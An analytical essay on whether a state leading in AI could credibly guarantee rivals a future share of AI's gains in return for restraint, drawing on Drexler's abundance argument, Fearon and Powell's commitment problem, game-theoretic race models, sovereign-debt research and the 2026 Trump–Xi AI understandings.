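# Credible Guarantees of Future Shares to Parties That Fall Behind in AI Development

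## What the guarantee would promise and where AI stands now

Several states and companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and each has reason to fear coming second. The winner could gain enormous wealth and perhaps military superiority, and fear of losing pushes everyone to move faster and test less. To weaken that fear, a state that is ahead could promise its rivals a stated share of what AI later produces, or a say in how it is used, if they stop racing now. A *guarantee* is that promise together with whatever makes others believe it. The party ahead is the *leader*, and a party that has fallen behind, or expects to, is the *laggard*. In the case that gets the most attention, the United States leads and China lags. Two laboratories can also be leader and laggard, but if they share a country, a court has authority over both, while no comparable body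 has authority over two great powers.

### Why a share could be enough

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk in London, the engineer Eric Drexler first considered two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, where one party's gain is the other's loss. Growth of 50 per cent barely changes this. If each starts with half a unit and one takes 90 per cent of the enlarged total, the other ends with 0.15 units, less than a third of what it had. Drexler then let the stock grow a thousandfold, as very advanced automation might allow. If one party again takes 90 per cent, the other ends with 100 units, two hundred times what it started with. He also assumed that people value resources roughly by their logarithm, so that each tenfold increase matters about as much as the one before. A party that ends with half of the thousand units has gained three tenfold increases. Taking the other half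 would add only 0.3 of a tenfold step, and the attempt would create a conflict that nobody otherwise had to fight. Drexler concluded that "greed brings risk" and that it is better to aim for a division the others find reasonably fair. He returned to the argument in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, in August 2024, adding that it holds even where the division itself is zero-sum.

If utility is logarithmic, as Drexler assumes for illustration, a secure share of a vastly larger total beats a gamble on all of it. This assumption suits food, medicine and housing fairly well, but it suits rank and military safety badly, because there a party cares how it compares with its rival. Drexler says people object to others' wealth because the wealthy tend to use it at their expense.

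The larger difficulty is making the share "secure". Drexler compared having a reasonable share with having everything, and a laggard with only a promise has neither. His scheme also needs military and security systems that nearly all sides regard as benign, which he admitted was "a harder story to tell". By his arithmetic, a leader loses very little by giving a tenth of the total to someone else, which makes an honest offer plausible. The arithmetic doesn't cover what happens if the leader changes its mind and nobody can hold it to the offer.

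### The exchange in three steps

First, the laggard slows or halts its most advanced AI work, perhaps accepts limits on its *compute* (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems), and promises not to steal or sabotage the leader's models. The leader will want *verification*, meaning some way to check that the laggard is doing what it agreed to do.

Power then shifts toward the leader, which keeps developing while the laggard holds back. The gap between them widens, partly because the laggard kept its word.

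Finally, the leader is due to pay.

The problem is that the laggard performs first and the leader last, and in between the laggard loses *leverage*, meaning the harm it could still do or the help it could still withhold if the leader *reneges* (breaks the promise after the other side has done its part). By the end of this shift, the leader might hold a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so great that it can secure the outcomes it wants and no other party can stop it. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how Washington might use such offers, speculates that this could come from new weapons of mass destruction, enormous wealth and autonomy, or technology that makes the leader immune to nuclear strikes. Such immunity would remove a laggard's *second strike*, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack.

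Political scientists call the general pattern a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one side will later be able and tempted to break it. The leader's government may fully intend to pay, and the laggard may even believe this, but still refuse because it has to predict what the leader will do years later under different conditions. The laggard needs a *credible commitment*, a promise that others expect the promiser to keep because it will still suit or bind the promiser when the time comes. According to the essay, if other states come to think that the United States could defect without much harm to itself, they may turn down deals they would otherwise like, whether or not they are right about American technology. The essay calls the question of how to stay credible near a decisive advantage formidable and leaves it outside its scope.

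### What the leader could offer

Most writing on the subject is about what could be shared rather than whether it would be. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis of a report from the research centre GovAI, sorts the possibilities into the inputs for building AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. *Sharing the AI Windfall* adds security and a say in decisions. The table below combines the two lists, and its last column shows what a leader that regretted the bargain could do about each item.

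| What the leader promises | Forms it could take | How the leader could back out |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Aid to governments or directly to citizens, a percentage of an index of AI profits, cheap disaster insurance, entry to AI-run investment funds | Stop paying |
| Access to models | Narrow systems for health care or logistics, general systems some generations old, monitored accounts on better ones | Close the accounts |
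| Technology and compute | Medical cures, power grids, clean energy, data sets, algorithms, training for engineers, chips or time on them | Halt new deliveries; it cannot recall knowledge or equipment already abroad |
| Safety from attack | A defence pledge, defences against missiles, cyberattacks or engineered disease, an undertaking not to build certain offensive systems | Ignore the pledge, or build the systems |
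| Seats and votes | A part in testing models, places on ethics commissions, rights over decisions to develop or deploy | Decide without the others |

Money is the simplest item to promise, but its form matters. A fixed sum that looks generous today would be trivial after a thousandfold expansion, so a contract based on Drexler's argument would have to promise a percentage. That would lead to disputes over what counts as a gain from AI and who does the accounts.

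Access to models is the most adjustable form of sharing. Whoever controls a system can choose which generation to share, filter its answers, monitor how the recipient uses it, limit its speed or the number of copies running at once, and lend computing time that can run existing models but not train new ones. *Sharing the AI Windfall* treats these controls as ways to share without giving up a technological edge, and they work for that purpose. But they also let the leader reduce the laggard's share later without formally withdrawing it.

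The pledges about safety are unusual as part of a share of gains, because some take no resources to produce. They include assurances about how particular people would be treated, such as another state's party leaders. A government that fears a rival with overwhelming power might value a believable promise of this kind more than any payment.

Clare and colleagues object that markets may spread much of what is on this list anyway. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly available models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models is falling fast. If markets do this, a guarantee has value only for what the leader would otherwise keep back, namely its best systems, control over them, and the profits. Clare and colleagues also warn that some arrangements would make the recipient dependent, and that frontier states might use that dependence to influence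 it. A laggard that gave up its own programme and then relied on the leader's models for its hospitals and power stations would lose its own leverage and also give the leader a new way to put pressure on it.

Their survey of motives also shows that little of the benefit-sharing literature is about rivals. Most of it concerns economic growth in poorer countries, technological independence, or winning partners abroad. Only one listed motive, calming the competition by making defeat seem less damaging, closely matches the guarantee. The precedent in *Sharing the AI Windfall* has a similar limitation. The Marshall Plan, under which the United States paid to rebuild Western Europe after 1945, served American strategy, but it paid friendly countries at the outset and did not require them to give up a rival bid for supremacy and then wait for the money.

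### Benefits and power

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes two kinds of sharing. *Benefit-sharing* gives others gains without changing relative power much, while *power-sharing* gives them capability or control that does change it. Monitored use of an older model is benefit-sharing. Unmonitored use of the best model is power-sharing, as is any seat with a real vote. The essay describes the boundary as fuzzy. For example, a very lucrative payment that the payer can never revoke starts to look like power-sharing.

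A leader will probably prefer sharing benefits to sharing power, because it gives up little and stays ahead. But benefits alone may not win much cooperation. The essay argues that if the United States wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, China could worry that the United States would defect, keep complete control of the technology and leave it with little in return for stopping. China might even see an interest in attacking American data centres first. Sharing power would address that worry more directly, if China believed the promise.

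It also takes the bargain outside the abundance argument, because Drexler's calculation is about resources, which can grow for everybody at once, and relative power cannot. If China's power relative to the United States rises, America's power relative to China falls, whatever happens to the total. A laggard cares about both security and power, and the two seem to go together. The items in the table that a leader would find hardest to take back, such as equipment and know-how already in the laggard's hands, mostly add to the laggard's power, while the easily revocable ones, such as a monitored account, mostly do not. So a share that the laggard could regard as secure will probably reduce the lead that the leader was trying to protect and will spread dangerous capabilities more widely, and any guarantee should be judged against those effects.

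### Where things stand in December 2026

American laboratories release the strongest models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Outsiders can't give a more exact figure because the leading laboratories hold stronger models that they have not released. The gap in chips is wider. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese producers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Bessent was defending American export controls at the time, and his estimate was loose. If he is roughly right, the gap in models could grow, since developers need chips both to train the next generation and to run it at scale.

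Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the September meeting, Trump expected no new limits on AI. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), citing Bloomberg, quotes him as saying "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and reports that he said China felt the same. The two governments still agreed at that summit to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

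In November the language became warmer but not much more precise. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails", according to an NPR report cited by the blogger jacquesthibs in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Bessent supplied the one concrete point, saying both leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. More than a week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work.

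The Chinese record is less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. It contains no statement by Trump on AI and does not mention the military understanding that Bessent described. The two men also did not agree on regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

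An understanding about who gives the order in war does not require anyone to slow AI development or promise anyone a share of what AI produces. Bessent said that competition for supremacy would not affect the understanding and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead. Neither the Xinhua account nor the Reuters report records an offer by either president to divide what AI produces.

Clare and colleagues list OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the United Nations' advisory body on AI among those who have called for wider international sharing of AI's benefits. Such calls do not commit anyone to give a named rival a stated share in return for restraint. *Sharing the AI Windfall* comes closer to specific terms. It suggests that the United States could give competitors narrow, mainly defensive AI models if they credibly committed to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal the *weights*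 of American models, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. This is an outside writer's suggestion to Washington, and competitors would receive the models early, so it avoids the long wait for a future share.

At present, China can get only a licence to buy chips from the United States. The most advanced American AI chip it can buy is Nvidia's H200, from the company's second tier, and Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies had been renting computing power.

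## How doubt about the promise restarts the race

Political scientists who study the causes of war have explained why a laggard might turn down a generous offer. War destroys lives and wealth, so some division of what two states dispute should leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on such a division. One reason is that governments keep their real strength and resolve private and have reasons to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, which can cause war even between governments that know everything about each other.

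### The peace the weaker side expects

In Fearon's model of preventive war, state A's chance of winning a war against state B is about to rise and will then stay high. B would accept today's terms if they lasted, but it knows that A will demand more once it is stronger and that B will have to give way. A also wants to avoid a war and would like to promise restraint, but nobody could hold it to the promise. If B expects to lose a lot of power and a war would do it comparatively little harm, B does better by attacking now.

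B worries about the settlement A could later impose without fighting, even if it does not expect A to attack. Fearon traces this distrust to the situation, which will give A a reason to renege whatever its motives, so B need not think A unusually greedy or dishonest. His example is Europe before 1914, when Russia was growing stronger and Austria-Hungary feared what it would do in the Balkans. Russia could have offered to hold back there, but Fearon thinks such a deal was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, though it made German leaders readier to risk one.

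Finland in 1939 is a closer parallel to the AI bargain. Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. A laggard that stops its AI work makes the kind of concession the Finns feared, because it gives up its means of insisting on its share later. Fearon adds that repeated dealings can't sustain a bargain if a single betrayal may eliminate the victim.

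### When power moves faster than payment

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that several kinds of breakdown have the same cause. A party whose power is rising has to compensate its rival for not acting while the rival is still strong. The rising party can give some of this compensation now and promise the rest, but the promise is worth only what the rival could still enforce later. The rival acts if it can get more by acting now than from the immediate compensation and the enforceable part of the promise combined.

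Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year for ever, and both sides value each year's prize at 0.9 of the previous year's. The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the laggard contests the prize today, by racing flat out or by attacking the leader's programme, it has an even chance of winning the whole stream and loses 1 whatever the outcome. The contest is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the laggard. If it is also worth 4 to the leader, both would do better with a peaceful split of 5 each.

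Now suppose that by next year the leader could take everything without a fight, so the laggard will be unable to enforce anything. The leader can hand over this year's prize, worth 1, but anything else it offers, up to 9 in today's value, is a promise it could break without penalty. The laggard therefore chooses a contest worth 4 over a secure 1. Each side gets 4 when it could have had 5, even though neither has lied or miscalculated.

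With these numbers, Powell's general formula puts the most the leader can credibly offer at 1 + 0.9 × (10 − L), where L is what the leader could secure for itself next year. The example sets L at 10, so the second term is zero. For the offer to reach 4, L can be no higher than about 6.7, which means the laggard would have to remain able to enforce a claim to about a third of everything still to come.

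Whether the laggard fights also depends on how quickly its position weakens. Suppose the value of its contest falls gradually, from 4 this year to 3.4, 2.7, 1.9, 1 and then 0. If the leader hands over the whole prize in each of the first five years, the laggard never has a reason to fight, because each payment plus what it could still enforce the following year is worth at least as much as contesting. It gets nothing after that, but it has already received what its leverage was worth. Under Powell's condition, bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides jointly save by avoiding the contest. In the one-year version, the shift is worth 5 and the saving is 2.

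In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, the blogger OscarD (2025) applied Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He puts the chance that a country developing it alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50 per cent. A state that breaks a treaty ordinarily loses trade and military cooperation, but by definition nobody could impose such penalties on the holder of a decisive advantage. Its rivals would have to rely on its goodwill, which gives them a self-interested reason to go to war beforehand. OscarD thinks they would much prefer a guaranteed share of the resulting abundance to risking a nuclear war, and that they wouldn't find a rival's superintelligence intolerable in itself.

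Fearon himself is less convinced that the laggard would have no means of enforcing the promise. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even a state with a huge AI advantage couldn't reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block all of its missiles. If he is right, the laggard would remain safe from invasion, but that is much less than a share of the gains. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons could still attack first.

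### How much belief a promise needs

Powell's leader can buy time because the yearly prize is a large share of the total. With AI, most of the value would arrive after the shift in power. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on deals that parties can only make early, uses figures with a much larger gap between present and future resources. In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today and have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser would fall to 1. If both value resources by their logarithm, the gamble is worth the same to each of them as a certain 100 units. A deal could give each side 5,000 units, fifty times that amount.

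The leader couldn't pay for that deal in advance, so almost all of it has to be a promise. Even if the leader gave away everything it owns today, the laggard would have only 20 units, a fifth of what the gamble is worth.

Forethought also finds that the gain from a deal shrinks as the race becomes lopsided. At even odds the two sides together need only 200 of the 10,000 units to prefer a deal, so 98 per cent of the total is surplus. The surplus falls to 60 per cent at odds of 90 to 10 and to about 9 per cent at 99 to 1. An equal split suits both sides only while the American chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent. Forethought argues for dealing early because the odds tend to become more lopsided as the outcome becomes clearer. If the two sides would split the surplus the same way no matter when they agreed, the laggard has more reason than the leader to hurry, so it may have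 to offer the leader a larger share.

These sums assume that the deal holds. Forethought concedes that it might not, and argues that a sufficiently attractive deal can be worth making even with some chance of collapse. It doesn't say how large that chance could be, but its model can supply an answer. Let *p* be the laggard's chance of winning if it keeps racing, *q* the chance that the leader keeps its promise, *s* the laggard's promised share and *W* the total. A laggard that loses the race, or stops and gets cheated, ends with 1 unit, whose logarithm is zero. Racing is then worth *p* × ln(*W*) and stopping is worth *q* × ln(*sW*), so the laggard accepts only if

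*q* × ln(*sW*) ≥ *p* × ln(*W*).

The table gives the lowest *q* that satisfies this for laggards with different chances of winning.

| Total and promised share | Laggard's chance is 10% | Laggard's chance is 30% | Laggard's chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units, half | 11% | 32% | 54% |
| 10,000 units, one per cent | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 100 million units, half | 10% | 31% | 52% |
| 100 million units, one per cent | 13% | 40% | 67% |

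When the total is 10,000, an offer of half requires *q* to be about 1.08 times *p*, and an offer of one per cent requires it to be twice *p*. At 100 million, one per cent requires only 1.33 times *p*. A larger total makes smaller shares acceptable, as Drexler's argument would suggest, but the required *q* never falls below *p*. When the total is enormous, a share of it is worth nearly as much as the whole in logarithmic terms, so the laggard's choice depends mainly on whether it is more likely to win the race or to be paid. If it thinks winning is more likely, no increase in the total will persuade it to stop.

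A promise is therefore hardest to make work in a close race, even though a kept promise would create the most surplus there. A laggard with a one-in-ten chance of winning has much less to give up. The laggard also relies on its own estimate of its odds, so a government that overrates its laboratories will ask for more proof that the promise will be kept than an outsider would think necessary.

The table probably understates the *q* needed, because it assumes that a laggard that stopped and got cheated is no worse off than one that raced and lost. The one that raced might have kept a working AI industry and some bargaining power. Suppose the loser of a race keeps today's 10 units while a cheated partner falls to 1. With a total of 10,000 and an offer of half, the *q* needed rises from 54 to 68 per cent at even odds, and from 11 to 35 per cent for a laggard with a one-in-ten chance of winning.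 A weak laggard can accept a doubtful promise fairly easily only if stopping puts little of what it would otherwise keep at risk.

These thresholds all exist because the leader asks for something in return. If it promised a share whether or not the laggard stopped, the laggard would risk nothing by accepting, however little it trusted the promise. Such a promise wouldn't oblige the laggard to slow down, but it could still weaken the motive for racing if the laggard partly believed it, because losing would look less bad.

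### When racing endangers both sides

A race can also end badly for everyone, for instance if developers lose control of a system that they released too early. Suppose that racing carries a one-in-five risk of a catastrophe as bad as defeat. If stopping would remove that risk, a laggard would accept half of the 10,000 units at a *q* of 43 per cent, which is below its 50 per cent chance of winning. But the leader goes on developing AI after the laggard stops, so some danger remains. If the risk falls only to one in ten, the required *q* is 48 per cent. If the risk stays at one in five, it affects both options equally and the required *q* returns to 54 per cent.

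So a common danger makes a weaker promise acceptable only as far as the laggard's restraint reduces that danger. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are optimistic on this point. They argue that if superintelligence would be powerful enough to justify a race, the race would also risk great-power war, loss of control over the system and a dangerous concentration of power at home. They conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each side gets 10 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, and at most 2 if only one races. One government could then persuade the other to join it by credibly committing to hold back if its rival does.

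In another example, Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If Washington thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, it will go ahead despite the threat to humanity, because it doubts that China will hold back.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who choose when to deploy AI, with most of the prize going to whoever moves first. For some values of the prize, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both rush to deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for the leader and the follower, so a player choosing between the two positions considers only the difference between winning and losing. A believable share for the loser would reduce that difference.

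### What formal models find about commitment

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two identical countries pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives *A*, while the other adopts the technology later and receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

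A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* exceeds the gain, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and a country will hold back only if it believes the other will too.

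Abraham and colleagues don't include a promise to the loser, but one would raise *B* and, if the winner paid for it, lower *A*. With invented values of 100 for *A*, 10 for *B*, 0.3 for *x* and 10 for *c*, accelerating gains 18 and costs 10, so both countries race. Suppose each then promises to give the other 25 if it wins. If both are sure that the winner will pay, the gap between winning and losing shrinks from 90 to 40, the gain from accelerating falls to 8, and restraint becomes stable. If both think there is only an even chance of payment, the expected gap is 65 and the gain is 13, so they race again even though neither has withdrawn its promise.

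The model's two countries start level, so each might end up paying or receiving. This limits what the model can show about a guarantee, because a real leader would be promising to pay a country that had already fallen behind. Abraham and colleagues also studied a version in which the countries choose again each round and AGI may arrive in any of them. Cooperation lasts more easily if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the current round and steady progress brings large benefits in the meantime, because a country that cheats then has something to lose. They keep the chance of arrival constant but acknowledge that it might rise as the technology advances. The threat of future punishment would then weaken as AGI came nearer.

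*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models a race between companies. Firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that unsafe AI could cause a catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused the catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

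Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments. In their model, if one firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But this commitment covers the firm's behavior during the race, when rivals can speed up again if it cheats. A guarantee of future shares comes due after the race, when the laggard may no longer be able to respond that way.

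*Windfall clauses*, in which AI companies pledge in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, are closer to a guarantee of future shares. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which extends Tan's model, argues that such clauses need an outside party that can compel payment, and that no world government exists to do so. The paper instead proposes a voluntary fund that would draw its money from the gains of the race and spend it on speeding up safety research. States could join without a common enforcer, but a member that later gained a decisive advantage could stop contributing.

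## Why reputation stops enforcing the promise

Governments keep many promises that no court could enforce, often because they will want something from the same people later. If a state cheats a trading partner this year, that partner and others who were watching may be less willing to deal with it next year. Game theorists study this as a *repeated game*, in which players interact many times and can respond to each other's past actions. Fear of losing partners can hold a leader to a promise only up to a certain size, which can be calculated with simple algebra.

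### The limit that partners set

Suppose the leader owes the laggard *x* every year, and its dealings with the laggard and other partners are worth *v* a year to it. If the leader misses a payment, it keeps the *x* and still gets the value of this year's dealings, but from next year its partners stop dealing with it for good. The leader gives next year a weight of δ relative to this one, so δ = 0.95 means next year counts 95 per cent as much.

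A leader that always pays gets *v* − *x* every year, a stream worth (*v* − *x*)/(1 − δ). A leader that reneges gets *v* once and nothing from its partners afterwards. Comparing the two, it pays as long as

δ*v* ≥ *x*.

With δ = 0.95 and partners worth 20 a year (*v* = 20), the leader will pay up to 19 a year. If it owes 10, keeping its word is worth 200 and reneging is worth 20, so the promise is fairly safe. Suppose AI systems then supply almost everything the partners used to provide, and *v* falls to 0.1. The leader will pay at most 0.095. If it still owes 10, reneging saves it 10 a year and loses it only 0.1 a year.

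The condition doesn't depend on the leader's wealth. If the leader's income rose from 100 to 10,000 while *v* fell to 0.1, reputation would support a payment of less than a thousandth of one per cent of that income. Patience doesn't help much, because even a leader that cared about next year as much as this one would pay no more than *v*.

### What government borrowing shows

Sovereign debt, the money that governments borrow, is the closest case that economists have studied in depth. Aguiar and Amador (2013), in *Sovereign Debt*, call weak enforcement its defining feature because sovereign nations, unlike companies, don't answer to a legal authority. Lenders have still lent to governments for centuries, and economists disagree about why governments ever repay.

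One reason countries repay their loans is that they want to borrow again. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, give the example of a country that borrows after a crop failure and repays after a good harvest, because it may face another famine and need another loan. A country whose income varies more from year to year would suffer more from losing access to credit, so lenders can safely lend it more.

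Eaton and Gersovitz also describe borrowers on whom this threat doesn't work. A government that plans to borrow for some years and never again will repudiate its debts once it has to pay back more than it receives, so sensible lenders won't lend to it. Fast-growing countries may also have less reason to repay, since they don't expect to borrow again. An AI leader resembles both because it receives the laggard's restraint first, pays later, and expects to be so rich by then that it will never need such a bargain again.

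Bulow and Rogoff went further in *Sovereign Debt* (a 1988 working paper, published as an article in 1989), arguing that a reputation for repaying cannot support any lending to a small country. Suppose the country in the harvest example owes 10 in a good year. If it repays, lenders will advance it 10 in the next bad year, which it will then owe again. If it defaults and puts the 10 in a foreign account at 5 per cent, it will have 10.5 to spend in the bad year and will owe nothing. The account therefore insures it against bad harvests as well as the lenders did, and more cheaply.

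Their general proof extends this to debts and risks of any pattern. At some point a debt backed only by reputation reaches its peak relative to the country's future income. From then on, the country can use the money due to its creditors to buy insurance in advance, get at least as much protection, and still have money left over. Lenders can foresee this, so they don't lend.

Eaton and Gersovitz considered that a defaulter could save abroad, but they expected creditors to seize its foreign assets and leave it with little except gold. Bulow and Rogoff agree that creditors can do this, but argue that the law, rather than reputation, is then enforcing the debt.

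Bulow and Rogoff allow two exceptions. Default might damage other relationships, for instance by starting a trade war, but then the cost of the trade war limits what the country can borrow. Or particular lenders might offer something nobody else can, in which case the limit is the cost of replacing them. Likewise, *v* should count only what partners add beyond the leader's next best option, which for an AI leader may be its own machines. Unlike Bulow and Rogoff's defaulter, the leader wouldn't need a trustworthy foreign bank, because it could produce and store what it wanted at home.

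Evidence from actual defaults supports reputation more than their proof does. Eberhardt's *At Least Four Theories for Sovereign Default* compared explanations across developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2015. Reputation and spillovers from other countries explained default best, and the evidence for punishment was weaker. Graf von Luckner and Horn's *Beyond Market Exclusion* (2025) followed 54,881 loans and bonds that 120 such countries took from private foreign creditors between 1970 and 2020. It found that lenders rarely shut a defaulter out completely. About two thirds of defaulting governments found some new credit within a year, and the median wait was nine months, compared with earlier estimates of three to seven years.

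Defaulting still damaged a government's access to credit. More than half of its private creditors never lent to it again, new credit fell by 53 per cent on average, and recovery usually took more than a decade. So reputation has some force, though much of it comes from lenders quietly leaving rather than from a united boycott. Those who stay tend to specialise in risky borrowers. A leader that reneged on a guarantee could probably find similar partners, willing to deal with it because others had left. A leader with enormous wealth might also be unaffected by the decade of scarce credit that hurts a poor government in need of loans.

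Powerful states have also broken their promises and recovered. Mitchener and Trebesch (2021), in *Sovereign Debt in the 21st Century*, note that in 1933 the United States cancelled the *gold clause*, which had promised its bondholders payment in gold. Investors still regarded American bonds as riskless for much of the twentieth century. In 1934 all the main European debtors except Finland stopped paying what they owed the American and British governments from the First World War and its aftermath, and the United States, despite its power, did not get its money back.

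According to *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, lenders distinguish an excusable default, which follows from misfortunes that both sides had implicitly allowed for, from an unjustified refusal to pay. Guaranteeing a percentage of the leader's gains would allow for misfortune automatically, since the payment would fall in a poor year. But the laggard would have to be able to tell a poor year from one in which the leader hid its gains.

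### Audiences at home and abroad

A government that breaks a public promise may also face *audience costs*, which are penalties from people who heard the promise and saw it broken. Voters can remove a leader, and other states can stop trusting the country. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether such costs could make credible a US promise not to use a decisive advantage to threaten its rivals' survival. That promise is narrower than a promise to share the gains, because Washington would only have to refrain from making such threats.

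They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. But they also cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. Even if that holds for promises of restraint, a guarantee would need voters to defend large transfers to a rival every year, when they could see the cost.

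Foreign audiences may fail to enforce the promise for a different reason. States hold one another to account through repeated dealings, so they need future chances to penalize a state that breaks its word. Patell and Guest point out that a state with a decisive advantage might outgrow the international system or care much less how others treat it. This corresponds to the fall in *v* in the algebra above.

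A good record helps before that point. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends that the United States make some promises about sharing AI benefits in the coming years and visibly keep them. Patell and Guest agree that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance easier to believe, but they warn that a government's behaviour under today's constraints may reveal little about how it would behave without them. When partners were worth 20 a year, the condition predicts that an honest government and a cynical one would both have kept their promises. Whether the leader can show which kind it is by some costly act is a signalling problem.

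### Generosity becomes cheap, up to a point

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China might both prefer an agreed split before the race is decided, but that once one of them has superintelligence, it will no longer have an incentive to share. This may be too strong. The repeated game leaves out any wish to keep one's word, or any discomfort at leaving another country poor. A very rich leader might give up so little by keeping its promise that even a mild motive of this kind would be enough.

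How much the leader minds keeping its promise as wealth grows depends on what it promised and how it values wealth. Suppose total wealth grows from 100 units to 10,000, and the leader has promised either a fixed 10 units or 10 per cent of the total, which are the same amount at the start. The table shows how much more or less the leader minds paying after the growth.

| How the leader values wealth | Fixed payment of 10 units | Payment of 10 per cent |
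|---|---|---|
| Every unit matters equally | Unchanged | 100 times higher |
| Every tenfold increase matters equally (the logarithm) | About 100 times lower | Unchanged |
| Extra wealth soon adds almost nothing (utility of −1 divided by the total) | About 11,000 times lower | 100 times lower |

So the argument works well for a fixed sum, unless the leader values every unit equally. It is much weaker for a percentage, because the amount owed grows with the total. A leader with logarithmic utility minds giving up a given percentage just as much at 10,000 units as at 100. The loss is small, but it doesn't shrink as the leader gets richer. Losing a tenth of its wealth matters less than a twentieth as much to such a leader as a tenfold change in wealth. A percentage keeps getting easier to give up only for a leader whose wants are soon satisfied.

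The leader may still care a lot about gaining more resources after it becomes rich. Forethought notes that people with impartial moral aims may value resources more nearly in proportion to their amount, because more resources let them do more good. A government that wanted to fill the galaxy with flourishing societies could therefore resent giving up the promised share more than one that wanted only comfort and safety.

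The laggard's doubts make this worse. In Forethought's evenly matched race for 10,000 units, a laggard certain of payment would settle for one per cent, which the leader could easily give up. If it thinks payment is only slightly more likely than not, it will want about half. With logarithmic utility, giving up half lowers the leader's utility about 69 times as much as giving up one per cent. The larger share in turn gives the laggard more reason to doubt the promise. A laggard with little chance of winning can avoid this, because it may accept a small share even if it doubts the promise.

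A leader that wants lasting military superiority may also refuse to pay a sum it could easily afford if the money would help a rival rebuild its armed forces. Its wish to be generous may fade as it gains power, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift" problem. Officials' aims can change, and a change of government can replace the officials themselves, so rivals may expect American preferences to become more aggressive as the United States nears dominance.

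### Willing partners and temporary leads

A dominant leader might still value partners who cooperate freely. Patell and Guest accept that audience costs are unlikely to fall to zero, because a country that broke its word might have to rule as a tyrant when it could have outgrown its rivals and been widely admired. They think the remaining audience costs are probably too small to make a promise credible by themselves.

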